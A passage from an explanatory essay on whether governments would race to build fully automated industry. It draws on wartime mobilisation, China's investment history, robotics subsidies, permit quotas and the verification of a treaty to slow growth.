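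America could expand its arsenal quickly without a collapse in living standards because it had idle workers. Unemployment fell from about 15% in 1940 to just over 1% in 1944, and many people worked longer hours. Total output grew by about three-quarters in those four years. A fully automated economy that already ran its plants day and night would have no such reserve, so building more missiles would mean building fewer machines or consumer goods.

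When the government stopped buying weapons, output fell by more than a tenth while consumption jumped. Companies had learned a lot about mass production during the war, and some of the new plants went on to make civilian goods. But most of what the country had produced at the peak, from bombers to ammunition, could not help produce anything else.

The war also shows that democracies can shift their output as drastically as dictatorships when voters fear an enemy. They may be at a disadvantage in the years before a war, when the threat is still uncertain.

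### China's high-investment decades

China copied the Soviet approach with disastrous results before it found one that worked. During the Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, the government requisitioned pots and pans to make steel in backyard furnaces, as Gerring and colleagues recount. Official accounts put the share of income going into accumulation at almost 44% in 1959. But a high investment rate helps only if the investment produces something people can use, and much of the steel was useless. Tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed.

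Investment reached a similar share half a century later, with very different effects. It rose from about 34% of output in 2000 to about 47% around 2011, while household consumption fell from about 47% of output to 35%. State banks paid savers little interest, and companies kept much of their profit. But output grew by about 10% a year, so household consumption roughly doubled in a decade even as its share shrank, and few people had to consume less than before.

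This is the most encouraging precedent for a government that wants rapid automated growth without a revolt. Such a government can keep consumption at a low share of output for many years if the amount consumed keeps rising. In an economy that grew by 40% a year, households could consume 20% more each year while consumption's share of output fell by a seventh.

China's investment later produced less growth. In the 2000s it invested about 40% of output and grew by 10% a year, so each extra dollar of yearly output took about $4 of investment. More recently it has invested about the same share and grown by about 5%, so each extra dollar has taken about $8. The workforce has stopped growing, and some of the money went into apartments that nobody lives in. Full automation would remove the shortage of workers, but officials who have to meet growth targets could still order buildings that nobody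 needs.

### What governments pay for now

Governments are not yet spending on robots as if their survival depended on it. In March 2025, China announced a state-backed fund meant to attract about 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion) over 20 years for robotics, AI and other advanced technologies. That averages about $7 billion a year, or 0.04% of Chinese output. The five largest American builders of AI infrastructure spent more than 50 times that yearly average in 2025. In April 2025, South Korea set up an alliance of companies and universities with a target of more than 1 trillion won (about $700 million) for humanoid robots by 2030.

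These figures understate China's effort, since local governments and state banks also support robot makers with land and cheap loans. The largest American subsidies have gone to chips, including $39 billion for factories under a 2022 law. Shulman sees chip subsidies and export controls, adopted before AI had altered the balance of power, as early signs of the fear that could later drive a race. Governments could treat robot factories the same way once generals believed these factories would decide a war.

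### Permits and quotas

Governments could also slow the expansion by withholding permits or taxing capital income. When returns are high, though, investors would quickly respond to a tax by building elsewhere.

A quota on new factories would slow growth much more than a delay in granting permits. If permits take two years but officials grant as many as companies request, companies can apply in advance. A company growing at 0.6 a year would have to apply now for the plants it will want when it is 3.3 times as large, which is awkward but feasible. Suppose instead that an economy has $100 billion of capital and a quota of $60 billion of new plants a year. After five years it has $400 billion of capital, instead of the $2 trillion it would have had by growing at 0.6 a year. An office that can process only a fixed number of applications has the same effect as a quota, even if nobody intends it.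 Shulman expects AI lawyers and AI officials to speed up the paperwork.

Local limits on robots would mostly move the factories elsewhere. If one American state kept robots out, Binder argues, the build-out would move to neighbouring states that allowed them, and those states would collect the profits. Shulman expects some countries to compete for it, as the United Arab Emirates did when it built up Dubai. A government might give up slightly higher income to protect its coastline, but refusing would be harder if a neighbour's income were rising a hundredfold.

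Shulman thinks it is misleading to cite nuclear power as evidence that regulation would stop the expansion, as people often do. Many rich countries restricted nuclear power even though it was safer than coal, but France could not sell its cheap electricity to the whole world, and no country became militarily helpless because it had too few reactors. Nuclear weapons are a closer parallel, because the great powers built them or relied on an ally that had them. Automated industry would combine that military pressure with a far larger economic reward than reactors offered.

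### Could rivals agree to slow down?

Shulman doesn't regard a race as inevitable. Each great power would probably dislike being helpless more than it would enjoy dominating the others, so all of them could gain from an agreement that prevented either outcome. Voters might want one too if the economy changed as much within a single government's term as it did during the whole Industrial Revolution. Shulman thinks even enthusiasts for growth might accept an economy that doubled every year instead of every month, but he doubts governments would hold growth down for long once the public knew it could soon bring cures for common diseases.

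An agreement would need inspectors and a way to punish cheating, and Shulman warns that governments have to prepare years in advance. For instance, they could begin tracking advanced chips before they know whether they want to limit them. Binder is more pessimistic, arguing that even if the United States and China both gave up the technology, they would have to stop every other country from importing or developing it, and the temptation would never go away.

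Compounding growth makes rivals afraid of falling behind, but a country that cheated on a treaty would need time to pull ahead, which gives inspectors some time to catch it. Suppose a treaty limits growth to 0.3 a year and one country secretly grows at 0.8. Its economy would be 65% larger than the treaty allows after one year and 2.7 times as large after two. It could hardly hide this, because satellites can see new steelworks and power stations. A secret industry that began at 1% of the size of the country's economy would be easier to conceal, but even growing at 0.8 a year, it would need about nine years to match the rest of the economy growing at 0.3.

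A small country that refused to sign would be a real threat, but a slower one than Binder's argument suggests. If it had 1% of the world's industry and grew at a rate of 0.8 a year while everyone else stood still, it would overtake the rest of the world combined in just under six years. Foreign investors could shorten that time by shipping it machinery. The treaty's members could lengthen it by refusing to sell machine tools and chips, but each member would have to forgo both the sales and the growth through at least one change of government.
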